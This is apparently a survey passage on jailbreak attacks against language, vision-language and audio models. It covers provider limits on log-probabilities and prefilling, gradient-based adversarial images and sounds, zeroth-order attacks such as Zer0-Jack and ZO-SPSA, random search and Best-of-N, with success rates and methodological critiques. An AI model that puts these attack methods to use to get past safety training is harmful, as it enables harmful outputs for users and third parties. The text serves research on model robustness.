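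**Google.** In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users of the Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro previews report that requests for log-probabilities, which had previously worked, began to return an error. A developer, J_Kvt, later asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*) and was told that it was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. A newer version of Google's *Content generation parameters* has dropped the section on them. The forum reply does not cover Gemini 4 Argon, which Google (2026) released in October, so it is less certain whether that model returns them.

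**Anthropic.** Claude models did not return probabilities in 2024, and there is no sign that this has changed. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that accepts requests written for OpenAI's interface. The service ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty. It also ignores a setting that OpenAI offered for making chosen tokens more or less likely.

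Anthropic has also reduced users' control over the reply. Developers could once prefill a Claude reply, but Claude 4.6 and later models do not support this, according to a software vendor's changelog, Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list prefilling among the features that can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, both released in September, reject requests that force the model to call a tool.

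Limits on temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, affect text-only searches too. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same reply each time, and Park and colleagues used that setting so that chance would not distort their comparisons. Anthropic now rejects any value below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models, and OpenAI does not allow the setting with reasoning on. Attackers and safety testers then need more replies to compare two inputs.

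The providers do not give safety as the reason for these changes in their documents, but the changes make some published results hard to repeat. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that the two earlier text attacks stopped working on OpenAI's models after OpenAI changed how one setting behaves. Their own results on five of the six Claude models relied on prefilling. Chen and colleagues' direct attack on GPT-4o depended on features of OpenAI's 2024 interface, and GPT-6 Astra does not supply the probabilities the attack needs.

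### The case for exposing probabilities

Output probabilities also have ordinary uses. When Google introduced them, Dong argued that seeing the alternatives to a model's output would help developers understand that output and build more reliable applications. One developer in the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* uses them to measure a model's confidence when it sorts items into categories. If the model labels one complaint "billing" with a probability of 0.98 and another with 0.55, the developer can send the second to a person.

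This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that labels given a probability of about 0.8 are right about 80 per cent of the time. A developer can check that against examples with known answers, but only if the interface returns the probabilities. In the thread about GPT-5, a user who had lost access to them asked for another way to score confidence.

Safety auditors would benefit from token probabilities for the same reason as attackers. Suppose one model has a 0.5 per cent chance of complying with a dangerous request and another has a chance of one in a million. An auditor who samples 100 replies from the first model has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing only refusals, and may conclude that the two are equally safe. Token probabilities could reveal, with far fewer samples, a difference in how the two models begin their replies. Researchers can study this on open models,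 but the results may not hold for the commercial models that most people use.

Chen and colleagues conclude from their attack that revealing even partial probabilities might be dangerous, and ask providers to balance transparency against risk. Withholding probabilities removes the signal that ZO-SPSA and Zer0-Jack rely on, but it did not protect the six Claude models from 2023 and 2024 that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested. They report success on all 50 test requests for each model, by prefilling or by transfer from another model. However, GPT-4 judged the replies and wrongly counted several from Claude 2.1 as successes.

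## Searching images and sound with exact gradients

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute how the likelihood of an affirmative reply changes with every pixel value of an image. Projected gradient ascent uses this to search in many small rounds. Each round moves every value slightly in the direction that raises the likelihood, then brings back any value that has left the permitted range:

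$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_B\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p(a_i \mid q_i, x_t)\Big).$$

Here x_t is the image after t rounds, α is the step size, and B is the set of permitted images. The projection Π_B replaces an image outside B with the nearest image in B. The fast gradient sign method takes one such step, and the repeated version is called projected gradient descent in papers that minimise a loss. Some attacks step along the gradient itself instead of its sign.

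If the image doesn't have to look ordinary, B contains every valid image, and the projection only keeps values between 0 and 255. The search can then start from random noise or plain grey. If the result has to look like an ordinary picture x_0, the attacker limits the change in each value to at most ε, written ‖x − x_0‖_∞ ≤ ε. For example, if a value starts at 100 and ε is 8 brightness levels, which papers write as 8/255, the value can range from 92 to 108. If a step takes it from 107 to 109, the projection moves it back to 108. This correction takes almost no computation because the bound applies to each value separately.

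### The first image attacks

Qi et al. and Carlini et al. published the first of these attacks within weeks of each other in mid-2023. Carlini et al. searched for images that made a model begin its reply with a chosen toxic phrase, and succeeded every time on LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. LLaVA needed the smallest image changes, about a third the size of those MiniGPT-4 needed, so details of a model's design affect how easy it is to attack. However, an attack counted as a success if the chosen phrase appeared anywhere in the reply. In the paper's text experiments, the same rule counted a reply as a success when Vicuna swore and then said it was joking. The perfect score therefore shows that the attack can control a few words of the reply, but a jailbreak requires more than that.

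The toxic-corpus attack by Qi and colleagues had a much broader effect. The corpus had only 66 sentences, all abusing particular groups or humanity in general, yet the resulting images also made MiniGPT-4 more likely to write disinformation and help with violent crime. Qi and colleagues explain this by analogy with prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a new task by training a few input vectors and leaving its weights unchanged. In this analogy, the image supplies the vectors and the sentences serve as a few examples of a harmful task. On the 1,225 provocative prompts, the best images raised the share of toxic replies from about a third to 67.2 per cent for MiniGPT-4 and 61.3 per cent for InstructBLIP, and from under a tenth to 52.3 per cent for LLaVA with LLaMA-2-Chat.

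Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, returned to affirmative targets and tested how much an image must be changed for the attack to work. They attacked LLaVA with LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, starting from a picture of the Eiffel Tower, and manually judged the replies to 100 unseen requests. The table shows their success rates beside those of Qi and colleagues on MiniGPT-4. The two papers used different requests and objectives, so only the trend within each column is meaningful.

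| Largest change to any value | MiniGPT-4, disinformation | MiniGPT-4, violence and crime | LLaVA, mixed harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 48.9% | 50.1% | 4% |
| 2/255 | not tested | not tested | 8% |
| 4/255 | not tested | not tested | 76% |
| 8/255 | not tested | not tested | 92% |
| 16/255 | 58.9% | 80.0% | 92% |
| 32/255 | 74.4% | 87.3% | 90% |
| 64/255 | 84.4% | 81.3% | not tested |
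| No bound | 91.1% | 84.0% | 64% |

On LLaVA, a change of four brightness levels was enough for most requests, while two levels achieved almost nothing. The drop to 64 per cent without a bound is surprising, because the unbounded set includes every bounded image, so a perfect search would reach at least as high a likelihood. In the failures Bailey and colleagues examined, the image made the model reproduce the target opening exactly and then not answer the request, which they suspect is due to overfitting. If they are right, a tight bound can help an attacker by stopping the search before it finds images that make the model agree to a request without fulfilling it.

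Bailey and colleagues used the same search for other goals. They made LLaVA output a chosen sentence, whatever the user asked, in 94 to 100 per cent of tests with bounds of 4/255 or more. When they confined the changes to a fixed square covering 7 per cent of the image, the attack still worked 95 per cent of the time. In another experiment, they searched for an image that would make the model produce the same full set of token probabilities as if it had read a text instruction saying that the Eiffel Tower is now in Rome. With no bound on the changes, 85 per cent of answers were consistent with this false claim, including answers about which river runs nearby, compared with only 5 per cent under a bound of 8/255. Some behaviours therefore need far larger changes to the image than an agreeable opening does.

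### One image for many requests

Niu and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether an image can work on requests that the search never used. They optimised images to make affirmative replies to harmful requests from AdvBench likely, starting from uniform grey and setting no bound on the changes. In one setting, they optimised a separate image for each request. In the other, they optimised a single image on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others.

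| Model (2023) | One image per request | Shared image, 25 training requests | Shared image, 100 unseen requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 with LLaMA-2 | 77.5% | 88% | 92% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 77.0% | 92% | 92% |

The shared image did at least as well on unseen requests as on those it was trained on. On MiniGPT-4, the rise from 88 per cent of the 25 training requests to 92 per cent of the 100 test requests means little, since one more success in training would have made the rates equal. The 92 per cent also has a margin of error of about five points. Placing the image after the text instead of before it made almost no difference.

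It is harder to tell how much of this is harmful help, because Niu and colleagues' white-box results do not separate direct answers from rephrasings of the request. The results also lack a success rate for an ordinary picture, though this probably matters less here than it would for a Vicuna-based model, since Bailey and colleagues measured a rate of only 4 per cent on LLaVA with LLaMA-2. Niu and colleagues' images also worked on four other models, though less often, and the same method produced text jailbreaks.

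### Why many requests may beat one

Niu and colleagues found that an image optimized for several harmful requests together works better on each one than an image made for that request alone. They note that GCG had shown the same pattern on text, and they attribute it to harmful requests being closely related.

The objective sums log-likelihood over all the targets, which could explain how this happens. Suppose the search can make one of two changes to an image. The first makes the particular wording of one target more likely and raises only that target's log-likelihood, by 2. The second makes the model more likely to agree in general and raises every target's log-likelihood by 0.5. With one target, the first change improves the objective more (2 against 0.5), but with 25 targets the second does (12.5 against 2). The first change may produce the target sentence and nothing useful after it,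 while the second is more likely to carry over to the rest of the reply and to other requests. This fits both the prompt-tuning analogy and the overfitting that Bailey and colleagues suspected.

But the evidence for this account is indirect. None of these papers varied the number of requests while holding total computation fixed, and a joint search may simply receive a more reliable gradient. Training on many requests also doesn't prevent overfitting, since Bailey and colleagues' unbounded image overfit despite being trained on a collection of requests.

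### One change for many pictures

Niu and colleagues also tried a harder task, in which the user supplies the picture and the attacker may only add a small change δ to it. The same δ has to work on any picture of a given kind, such as photographs of firearms, so the objective sums over pictures as well as requests:

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{j} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p(a_i \mid q_i, x_j + \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p < \epsilon.$$

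They ran a separate search for each of eight categories, using 25 requests and 10 pictures, and tested the result on 5 new requests and 10 pictures. On MiniGPT-4 with LLaMA-2, the test success rate ranged from 0 per cent for suicide to 38 per cent for bombs. On MiniGPT-v2, it ranged from 6 to 38 per cent. The figures for individual categories are rough because each category had only five test requests.

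Across the eight categories, success averaged about 33 per cent in training and 12 per cent in testing on MiniGPT-4, and 37 and 15 per cent on MiniGPT-v2. The search often failed even on its training data, and the changes that worked there carried over poorly to the test data. Bailey and colleagues passed 90 per cent with barely visible changes to one known picture, so the bound alone is unlikely to explain the low success rates. Having to fit many pictures at once probably accounts for much of the difference.

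### Searching sound

A digital recording is also a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second, and many audio models turn it into continuous vectors, much as vision-language models do with pictures. An attacker with the weights can therefore use the same gradient search. Some models, such as SpeechGPT, instead convert sound into discrete tokens, which blocks the gradient as Chameleon's image tokenizer does.

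In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) applied the toxic-corpus objective to SALMONN-7B, a 2023 model that combines two audio encoders with Vicuna. They used the same 66 sentences as Qi and colleagues and left the text prompt empty during the search so that the sound would not depend on any one request. They paired each sound with harmful text prompts that the model normally refused. The best sounds succeeded on up to 65 per cent of prompts about the groups abused in the corpus, and less often on other kinds of harm. Random noise succeeded 8 per cent of the time, so a small part of the effect may come from confusing the model.

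One sound could also work with many recordings. Gupta and colleagues optimised a one-second burst of noise to precede four recordings, then tested it before a fifth. They held out each of the five recordings in turn, and success averaged 28.3 per cent. A burst optimised on all five and played alone reached 40 per cent. It also reached a lower loss than any sound optimised on a single recording, which is further evidence that a joint search can find something an individual one misses.

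One of SALMONN's encoders comes from Whisper, a speech recogniser, so Gupta and colleagues could use Whisper to transcribe the speech that the noise resembled to the model. The transcripts often became hostile first-person speech. In one case, a child's question about the highest mountain gradually became a statement about human hatred. When they limited the changes to ones listeners would not notice, the transcripts did not change from before the attack, but the sounds still succeeded 7 to 40 per cent of the time, so hidden speech cannot be the whole explanation.

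*AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) attacked eight audio models using affirmative targets. When the attacker was the user and could alter the whole spoken request, success varied widely between models. On Qwen2-Audio, 83.6 per cent of attempts worked, and 90 per cent of requests worked at least once in ten attempts. On LLaMA-Omni, no version of the attack worked on more than 64 per cent of requests, even with ten attempts at each. A classifier trained to recognise harmful replies judged whether attempts had worked.

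Chen and colleagues also report success rates near 100 per cent for an attacker who can only play a sound after someone else has finished speaking. The attack succeeded if the model answered an innocent question with a fixed, rude refusal. This disrupts the service, but the model gives no harmful help, so these are not jailbreak success rates. The experiment is still a clear test of whether training on many prompts helps a sound work on new ones. On Qwen-Audio, a sound optimised with one user's question worked on almost no others. When the search drew five questions at a time from a large collection, the sound worked on most unseen questions.

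### Playback and noise

A sound played in a room reaches the microphone mixed with echoes, unlike a sound file sent directly to a model, which arrives unchanged. Gupta and colleagues did not design their sounds to withstand this. When they played nine of them through a loudspeaker and recorded them on a phone, average success fell from 30 to about 13 per cent. Software that removes noise lowered success by 9.4 points, and short gaps in the sound lowered it by 7.2. Cutting out the highest and lowest frequencies did not weaken the attack.

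Chen and colleagues instead included echoes in the search. A room's impulse response r describes how the room delays and weakens a sound on its way to the microphone, and convolution, written ⊗, applies those echoes to a recording. For a recording s and a target a, the search becomes

$$\max_{\delta} \frac{1}{R} \sum_{j=1}^{R} \log p\big(a \mid (s+\delta) \otimes r_j\big),$$

where the r_j come from R different rooms. As with requests and pictures, averaging favours a change that works under many conditions.

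This attack got harmful answers from Qwen-Audio for 88 per cent of requests within ten attempts in a real room, with the loudspeaker two metres from the microphone. The sounds that forced the rude refusal worked for 100 or 70 per cent of questions, depending on where the loudspeakers stood, but for none when the search had left out the echoes. Across the eight models, the success rate for single attempts fell from 66–84 per cent at one metre to 22–44 per cent at three metres.

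Results for the two goals differed even more under compression and added noise. Added noise did the most to weaken sounds meant to draw out harmful answers, though more than 20 per cent of requests still succeeded within ten attempts. The sounds that forced the fixed phrase still worked over 90 per cent of the time.

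## Estimating gradients from output probabilities

An attacker with access to output probabilities can change an image slightly, measure how the probability of a chosen reply changes, and use this to estimate the gradient's direction. Zer0-Jack (2024) and ZO-SPSA (2026) use this technique, called zeroth-order estimation.

### The two-point estimate

Let f(x) be the loss for an image x with d pixel values. The attacker picks a small step μ and a random direction u, a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1. They measure the loss at x + μu and x − μu, divide the difference by 2μ to get the slope along u, and multiply that slope by u:

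$$\hat g = \frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x-\mu u)}{2\mu}\,u \;\approx\; \big(\nabla f(x)\cdot u\big)\,u.$$

The approximation comes from expanding the loss around x, where H is the matrix of second derivatives:

$$f(x\pm\mu u) = f(x) \pm \mu\,\nabla f(x)\cdot u + \tfrac{\mu^2}{2}\,u^\top H u \pm \dots$$

Subtracting the expansion of f(x − μu) from that of f(x + μu) cancels f(x) and the curvature term, so the remaining error in the slope shrinks in proportion to μ². A one-sided version, which compares f(x + μu) with f(x), keeps the curvature term, so the error of a single estimate shrinks only in proportion to μ.

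The loss f = (x₁ − 1)² + (x₂ − 2)² has gradient (−2, −4) at the origin. A step of 0.1 from the origin along u = (0.6, 0.8) gives a loss of 4.57, and the same step in the opposite direction gives 5.45. Dividing the difference, −0.88, by the distance between the two points, 0.2, gives a slope of −4.4 along u. Multiplying this slope by u gives the gradient estimate (−2.64, −3.52).

This is fairly close to the gradient because u happens to lie almost along it. The perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), has a slope of only 0.8 and gives the estimate (0.64, −0.48), whose first entry has the wrong sign. A small step against this estimate would still lower the loss, but only slightly. The same kind of step lowers the loss for any direction with a nonzero slope.

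The average of the two estimates is (−1, −2), which is also the average over all unit directions. It points the same way as the gradient but is half as long. In general, the average is the gradient divided by d. The squares of the entries of u add up to 1 and no entry is special, so each square averages 1/d, while products of two different entries average zero. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] \approx \mathbb{E}[uu^\top]\,\nabla f(x) = \frac{1}{d}\,\nabla f(x).$$

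### Why noise grows with dimension

Multiplying each estimate by d corrects the length of the average, but it also magnifies the part of each estimate that points the wrong way. For a very small step, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|d\,(\nabla f\cdot u)\,u-\nabla f\big\|^2 = d\,\|\nabla f\|^2 - 2\|\nabla f\|^2 + \|\nabla f\|^2 = (d-1)\,\|\nabla f\|^2.$$

For d inputs, the typical error is therefore √(d − 1) times the length of the gradient. With two inputs, it is as long as the gradient. With the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, it is about 388 times as long, because a random direction in that many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the gradient. Averaging m independent estimates divides the error by √m. Farzin, Pun and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the error that both grow with the square root of the dimension in *Spherical-Design Oracles for Zeroth-Order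 Optimisation* (2026).

Testing each pixel value separately would give a nearly exact gradient, but each image update would take 301,056 evaluations, two per value.

### Updating one patch at a time

Zer0-Jack reduces the dimension by working on one patch of the image at a time. Chen and colleagues divide a 224 by 224 pixel image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. They estimate the gradient for one patch with the rest of the image fixed, and update that patch before moving to the next. Each estimate covers 3,072 values, 1/49 of the total, and its typical error falls to about 55 times the length of the patch's gradient.

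This comparison doesn't account for the number of evaluations. One pass over the 49 patches takes 98 evaluations, which an attacker could instead use to make 49 estimates for the whole image. Averaging those estimates would also reduce the error to about 55 times the length of the gradient. Lower noise therefore cannot explain why patches would help when the number of evaluations is the same.

Chen and colleagues found that patches of 32 by 32 pixels worked better than larger ones, which they attribute to noise, and slightly better than smaller ones, which they think contain too little of the picture. But their algorithm updates the image once per patch, so a pass with smaller patches includes many more updates. They report the success rate for each patch size but not the number of evaluations, so the extra updates may account for some of the improvement over larger patches.

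The Zer0-Jack ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method, also suggests that patch-by-patch updates do more than reduce noise. The exact-gradient attack improved with the same updates and overtook Zer0-Jack. Exact gradients have no estimation noise to reduce, but they benefit from frequent updates because the attack recomputes the gradient after each patch instead of once for the whole image.

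### Are the estimates unbiased?

As Chen and colleagues define it, their gradient estimate is biased, although they call it unbiased. Their random directions have length 1 and their formula has no factor of d, the number of dimensions. The estimate's average over those directions is therefore the gradient divided by d, which is 3,072 for a patch, rather than the gradient itself.

The missing factor does little harm, because the average still points in the right direction and the attacker can correct its length with a larger learning rate, the number that multiplies each update. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, define unbiasedness only up to a constant factor and in the limit as the step shrinks to zero.

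A step of any practical size adds a second bias. With the factor of d included, the average estimate is the gradient of a smoothed loss, which replaces the loss at each point with its average over a small ball around that point. This gradient usually differs slightly from the true one. For example, the slope of x³ at x = 1 is 3, but a two-point estimate gives 3.01 with a step of 0.1 and 3.04 with a step of 0.2. Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, calls such an estimate "almost unbiased". According to Ma and Huang (2025), in *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization*, all widely used estimators have this bias. They construct unbiased estimators by randomly combining differences at several step sizes, but neither attack uses them.

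Making the step very small does not solve the problem, because a computer stores the loss with limited precision and the rounding error can be larger than the difference being measured. Chen and colleagues tried five step sizes on MiniGPT-4, each a tenth of the one before, and the attack succeeded on 43, 72, 95, 62 and 11 per cent of requests. Their main result for that model uses the middle step size. Since they compared step sizes on the same dataset as the main test, 95 per cent is probably a little optimistic for an attacker who has to choose a step in advance.

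### Are they dimension-free?

Guan and colleagues describe the gradient estimate in ZO-SPSA as "dimension-free". ZO-SPSA is short for zeroth-order optimisation using simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, a method Spall devised for engineering problems. It changes all the inputs at once, so each estimate needs two evaluations whether there are two inputs or 150,528, but the accuracy of the estimate still depends on the number of inputs.

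Spall argues that the errors in these estimates largely cancel over many updates, so changing all the inputs randomly at once can be as useful for optimisation as changing each one separately. In a simulated wastewater plant with 412 adjustable numbers, his method needed 160 measurements to reach about the same result that separate changes reached with 65,920. The dimension d still matters in comparison with exact gradients, because Ma and Huang show that even the best possible number of evaluations for reaching a fixed accuracy grows in proportion to d.

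ZO-SPSA also departs from Spall's method by drawing its random vector from a normal distribution. Spall's conditions rule this out because the formula divides the loss difference by each entry of the vector, and entries close to zero give enormous values. The departure doesn't matter here because ZO-SPSA keeps only the sign of each result, and dividing by a number gives the same sign as multiplying by it.

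Keeping only the sign has a larger effect because it reduces the information from two evaluations to a single bit, namely which of the two altered images has the lower loss. Every pixel value moves by the same amount, and that bit determines only whether the search adds or subtracts the whole random pattern. In the invented example for the fast gradient sign method, a step in random directions changed the loss by only about 1/390 as much as an exact sign step. Choosing the better sign only ensures that this small change is a decrease.

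### Zer0-Jack's results

Chen and colleagues tested Zer0-Jack on three open models from 2023, each built on a seven-billion-parameter language model. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, paired each with a random photograph, and optimised the image to make the model likely to begin its reply affirmatively. They used GPT-4 to judge the replies.

| Model | Ordinary picture | Random noise | Exact gradients | Zer0-Jack |
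|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 11% | 10% | 93% | 95% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1% | 0% | 91% | 90% |
| INF-MLLM1 | 1% | 0% | 86% | 88% |

The low success rates for ordinary pictures and random noise are good evidence that the search produced the effect. The differences between Zer0-Jack and exact gradients are too small to mean much, since with 100 requests each rate has a margin of error of four to seven points. The exact-gradient attack in this table also changed the whole image at once. The exact-gradient version with patches, which beat Zer0-Jack, is a fairer test of how much the attacker loses by estimating the gradient.

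On a second set of 168 requests, Zer0-Jack succeeded 95.8 to 98.2 per cent of the time on the same models. However, this set is easier. Even with a plain black picture, MiniGPT-4's answers counted as successes for 44 per cent of the requests. The set includes legal, financial and health questions, many of which a model may answer without any attack.

Chen and colleagues also report that Zer0-Jack needed 55 iterations on average, close to the 40 to 50 needed with exact gradients. If an iteration is one pass over all 49 patches, as their algorithm suggests, 55 iterations take about 5,400 evaluations of the model. An exact-gradient iteration on the whole image takes one forward pass and one backward pass, so Zer0-Jack would then need far more computation despite the similar iteration count.

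The clearer advantage is lower memory use, because backpropagation has to keep every layer's intermediate results until it has calculated the gradient, while a forward pass can discard them as it goes.

| Model | Exact gradients | Zer0-Jack |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, 7B | 11 GB | 10 GB |
| MiniGPT-4, 13B | 31 GB | 22 GB |
| MiniGPT-4, 70B | out of memory | 63 GB |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 22 GB | 15 GB |
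| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 39 GB | 25 GB |
| INF-MLLM1, 7B | 25 GB | 17 GB |

The paper's appendix lists the memory needed for exact gradients on the smallest MiniGPT-4 as about 19 GB instead of 11, so the saving there is uncertain. Zer0-Jack succeeded on 92 per cent of the 100 requests against the 70-billion-parameter version, which was too large for an exact-gradient attack on one A100 graphics card. Zeroth-order estimation can thus help even someone who has the weights but too little memory for backpropagation.

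The attack on GPT-4o is the only direct attack on a commercial model in either paper. It depended on features of OpenAI's 2024 interface, and it combined the image with a jailbreak prompt that Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote for text attacks. The prompt alone succeeded on 30 per cent of requests, the prompt with an ordinary picture on 18 per cent, and with an optimised image on 69 per cent. Each request cost about 80 cents in fees. Chen and colleagues say that without a jailbreak prompt the search would need far more iterations, so the result does not show that an image alone can jailbreak GPT-4o at a similar cost.

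The image probably helped, but it is hard to judge how much because the paper does not report how many replies counted towards each success rate. If every request had an 18 per cent chance of success on each independent try, at least one of six tries would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. Real requests differ in difficulty, so repeated tries would help less, but a fair comparison would still give the ordinary picture as many tries as the optimised one.

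All five step sizes that Chen and colleagues tried on MiniGPT-4 change each pixel value by far less than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. An attacker running an open model can feed it unrounded values, but saving the two altered images as ordinary files would round them to the same image, and the gradient estimate would be zero. The paper does not explain how the attack on GPT-4o dealt with this.

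### ZO-SPSA's results

Guan and colleagues optimised the image on Qi and colleagues' toxic corpus for most tests of ZO-SPSA. For one test, they instead optimised it on 66 examples from AdvBench, which pairs requests with affirmative replies, and judged the results on 100 other requests by hand. They set no bound on the changes to the image.

| Model (2023) | Success on 100 requests | Time to optimise the image |
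|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 83% | 10.3 hours |
| LLaVA with LLaMA-2-Chat | 73% | 19.4 hours |
| MiniGPT-4 | 60% | 29.5 hours |

These rates have margins of error of seven to ten percentage points. There are no success rates for an ordinary picture or for exact gradients on the same 100 requests, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the search.

ZO-SPSA is slower than the white-box attack, which uses exact gradients. With the toxic corpus, Guan and colleagues report running times of 22 to 55 hours for ZO-SPSA and 3 to 9 hours for the white-box attack. They ran the white-box attack for 5,000 iterations. They give ZO-SPSA's budget as 50,000 forward passes in one place and 50,000 iterations in another, which would take at least 100,000 passes. ZO-SPSA used less memory on all three models. On MiniGPT-4, for example, it used 16 GB instead of 32 GB.

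Guan and colleagues used the 1,225 provocative prompts from the original toxic-corpus experiments for their main comparison with exact gradients. The table shows the share of replies with at least one toxic attribute, given as ranges across bounds of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255.

| Model | No attack | ZO-SPSA, bounded | Exact gradients, bounded | ZO-SPSA, no bound | Exact gradients, no bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
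| InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 55.5–57.1% | 59.9–61.3% | 64.0% | 55.7% |
| LLaVA with LLaMA-2-Chat | 9.2% | 60.9–61.4% | 30.3–52.3% | 60.1% | 50.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 47.2–47.4% | 53.6–67.2% | 54.1% | 66.0% |

Exact gradients did better on MiniGPT-4, ZO-SPSA did better on LLaVA, and the result on InstructBLIP depended on the bound. A smaller test on MiniGPT-4 compared the two methods across 16 combinations of bound and type of harm. ZO-SPSA did better in four, tied in two and did worse in ten. The test used only 40 instructions across four types of harm, so a single instruction can account for a ten-point gap in one type.

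The smaller test's baseline is also a problem, because the rates for MiniGPT-4 without an attack are identical to those Qi and colleagues published. Guan and colleagues probably reused those rates, while GPT-4o judged their own attack. In the main text, they describe the scoring as an average over ten replies to each prompt, but in the appendix they count an attempt as successful if any of the ten replies was harmful, which would raise the rate considerably.

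ZO-SPSA's lead on LLaVA is surprising, since an attacker with exact gradients has strictly more information about the same loss. One possible explanation is that a lower loss on the corpus does not always mean more toxic replies to other prompts. Another is that noise in the image causes some of the toxicity. ZO-SPSA's tens of thousands of nearly random steps leave a lot of noise in the image, and Guan and colleagues did not test random-noise images for comparison.

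Several of the paper's results fit the noise explanation. LLaVA's toxicity hardly changed with the bound, and images optimised on the other two models affected LLaVA as much as images optimised on LLaVA itself. The loss fluctuated within a range during the search instead of falling steadily. Longer searches did not reliably raise the toxic share, which in one series was 39.7 per cent after 5,000 iterations, 54.0 after 10,000, 37.5 after 20,000, 36.0 after 30,000 and 47.2 after 40,000. The 54.0 per cent figure almost exactly matches the main result for MiniGPT-4 with no bound, so that result may be the best of several runs.

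Guan and colleagues instead interpret the fluctuating loss as a sign that an attack can work before the search has fully converged. They may be right, since Chen and colleagues' noise images had little effect on direct harmful requests, but Chen and colleagues ran different tests on partly different models. Running the 1,225 prompts with random images at each bound would be an easy way to settle the question.

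### Newer models

Chen et al. and Guan et al. both published at the EACL conference in March 2026, but the newest model either team attacked was GPT-4o, from 2024. Neither paper shows that zeroth-order estimation works against 2026 models, even where an interface still returns probabilities.

If the model reasons before answering, the estimates would be much noisier, because the two evaluations in each estimate could follow different sampled reasoning. If the model uses discrete image tokens, the loss difference would be zero whenever both altered images produced the same tokens. Neither paper tested reasoning models or models with discrete image tokens. Researchers could test both on recent open models, where they can compute every probability and compare the estimates with exact gradients wherever those exist.

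## Random search and repeated sampling

Like zeroth-order estimation, random search uses a model's output probabilities, but it does not estimate a gradient. It makes a change of any size and checks only whether the change helped, so it works on text tokens as well as pixels. Other methods need no probabilities and instead send the model many versions of a request and judge the replies.

### Random search on a token's probability

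Random search repeatedly proposes a random change to the current input, scores the result, and keeps the change if the score is better. In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues used it to find text strings that made a language model likely to agree to a harmful request. They scored each string by the log-probability of a chosen first token in the model's response, such as "Sure". If the current string gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001, the search discards a change that lowers this to 0.0008 and keeps one that raises it to 0.003.

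Random search needs no backpropagation, so it uses less memory than GCG and can run through an interface that returns probabilities. However, a failed proposal doesn't show what to try next, so narrowing the search space helps. Andriushchenko and colleagues entered a competition to find trigger phrases that the organisers had hidden in five versions of Llama-2-7B. A vocabulary of 32,001 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 phrases of five tokens. They compared the models' embedding tables to cut the vocabulary to 62 candidates or fewer for four of the models, which left under 10^9 possible phrases for each. They won the competition using random search over these shortlists.

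Random search also assumes that the same input always gets the same score. But GPT-4 Turbo returned varying log-probabilities over 1,000 identical requests, even with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero. Such noise can make the search reject improvements. For example, if a string with a true score of −5.0 happens to get a reading of −4.6, the search will then usually reject a change with a true score of −4.8.

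### How much the search contributed

Andriushchenko and colleagues report success on all 50 of their test requests for many text models of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge. In addition to random search, they wrapped each request in a hand-written prompt and, for most models, started the search from a string that had already worked on an easier request.

| Model | Prompt alone | With random search | With random search and a better starting string |
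|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B (2023) | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B (2024) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B (2024) | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o (2024), custom prompt | 72% | – | 100% |

The attack needed random search to succeed on Llama-3 but not on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On Llama-2, half of the successes depended on the starting string. The search's dependence on the prompt is clearest on GPT-4o, where the standard prompt never worked alone and adding random search barely helped. A prompt written for GPT-4o succeeded on 72 per cent of requests without any search. On R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, the standard prompt succeeded on only 12 per cent of requests even with random search and a better starting string, while a different prompt alone succeeded on 90 per cent.

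Random search keeps only the changes that improve its score, so it cannot make progress until it can detect an improvement. When an interface lists only the 20 most likely tokens, a good prompt can bring "Sure" onto the list, where the search can measure changes in its probability. The table has no results for random search without a hand-written prompt, so it gives little evidence of how well the search would work alone. The tests also used only text. Random search was chosen partly because it had worked against image classifiers, but these results do not show how well it would find a jailbreak image.

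### Best-of-N: random changes without a score

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) describes a method that searches without a score. It randomly alters the original request, sends it to the model and has a judge read the reply, repeating these steps until the judge flags a reply as harmful or the number of attempts reaches a limit, N. Each attempt starts from the original request, so earlier failures don't guide later attempts, and the method needs no more than text-only access.

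The alterations leave the request recognisable. For text, they include random capital letters and scrambled characters. For sound, they change features such as the spoken request's speed, pitch and background noise. For images, they vary the font, colour, size and position of the written request in a picture. Unlike optimised images, these pictures spell out the request.

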